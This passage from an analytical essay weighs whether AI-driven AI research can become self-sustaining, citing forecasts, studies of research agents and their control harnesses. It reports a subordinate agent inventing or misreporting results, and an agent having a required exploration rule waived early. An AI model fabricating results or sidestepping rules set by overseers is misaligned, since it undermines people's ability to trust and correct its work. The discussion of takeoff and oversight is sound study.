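The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in the same month. He wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a gap that large would mean AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The two calculations may not define the loop in quite the same way, but in both, the loop was too weak to sustain itself in September.

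That agreement is less certain than it looks, because the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising.

The return to research is also uncertain. If it is 1.9, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, even the average gain of 9% would be just enough for the loop to sustain itself. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, the return is below 1 and the loop is weaker than the table suggests.

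METR's October assessment came after both calculations and weakened one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. But as Burtsev pointed out, progress can be fast without amplifying itself, so the assessment doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Many forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

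Noahpinion also describes a reply by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics. AI went from unreliable arithmetic to major mathematical results within about three years, largely through enormous persistence on problems that people hadn't had time for, and Patel expects the same in AI research. The comparison works well for improvements that a quick test can confirm, but less well when checking an idea means training a large model, because repeated attempts then use up chips. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each further gain takes more resources, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

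### Where research depends on affordances

Research on software doesn't require a body, and agents already seem good at perceiving affordances if the term includes files and commands. For example, when four of the rented machines in the alarm project kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were much worse at judging what they could do themselves. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents didn't seem to realise this. They hurried through their early exploration, stopped with hours left, and spent less than half of their $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in an hour. The agents seem to have judged the time available by a person's abilities, unlike Warren's participants, who judged each step by the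 length of their own legs.

A better harness can fix only part of this. In the run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent then used up its budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

An AI's ability to act physically becomes important if a takeoff requires building new chip factories, data centres or laboratory equipment. People can do that work, but at human speed, so it would be one of the steps that limit the overall speedup under Amdahl's law. A takeoff that came only from better software could avoid most of that work.

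### Where research depends on self-correction

Where AI research provides quick outside feedback, an AI needs little ability to find its own mistakes. A search program like AlphaEvolve can produce thousands of variants and keep those that score best. AI agents have also caught some errors without an automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent noticed every one.

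Self-correction becomes necessary when an experiment takes weeks or its result has no score. The agents repaired sentences, statistics and code, but they didn't change the method that was producing weak papers. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar result from an Epoch AI study, where leading models didn't improve at a complex board game after playing it 30 times and keeping notes on what they had learned.

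One company researcher told Field and colleagues that a model crosses a threshold for self-improvement once it can evaluate its own answers, and that human time would then no longer limit progress. The AI reviewers' criticism suggests that models are partway to that threshold, and a developer could use such reviews to train models to do better research. But both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

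### Where research depends on layered control

The agents' harness had several control systems. A main agent assigned work to others and could check its time and spending at any point, and a separate agent reviewed the paper. But the reviewer could only give advice, and no controller could make the agents abandon a failing approach.

Engineers could supply a crude version of this power with a fixed rule, such as starting again from a new idea after three rejections in a row. For short projects with cheap experiments, that may be all the layered control research needs, because wrongly abandoning a good idea wastes little work. In a project that takes months, the system has to judge whether a particular failure is a reason to stop, which is the kind of judgment Sloman assigns to meta-management. A fixed rule also works only if the system has to follow it. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents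 to explore for 48 hours before they started writing, but let another agent waive the requirement, and one of the two settled on its approach after five hours.

People can also choose a project's directions and spot its dead ends themselves. If that takes 5% of the project's time, a company that automates everything else can still work up to 20 times faster, even if its AI never learns to do either. But supervisors have to understand the work before they can redirect it, and both reviewers found the agents' papers dense and hard to follow. If someone needs a full day to work out what a six-day project has found, the agents can't make that project more than six times faster, however quickly they do the rest.
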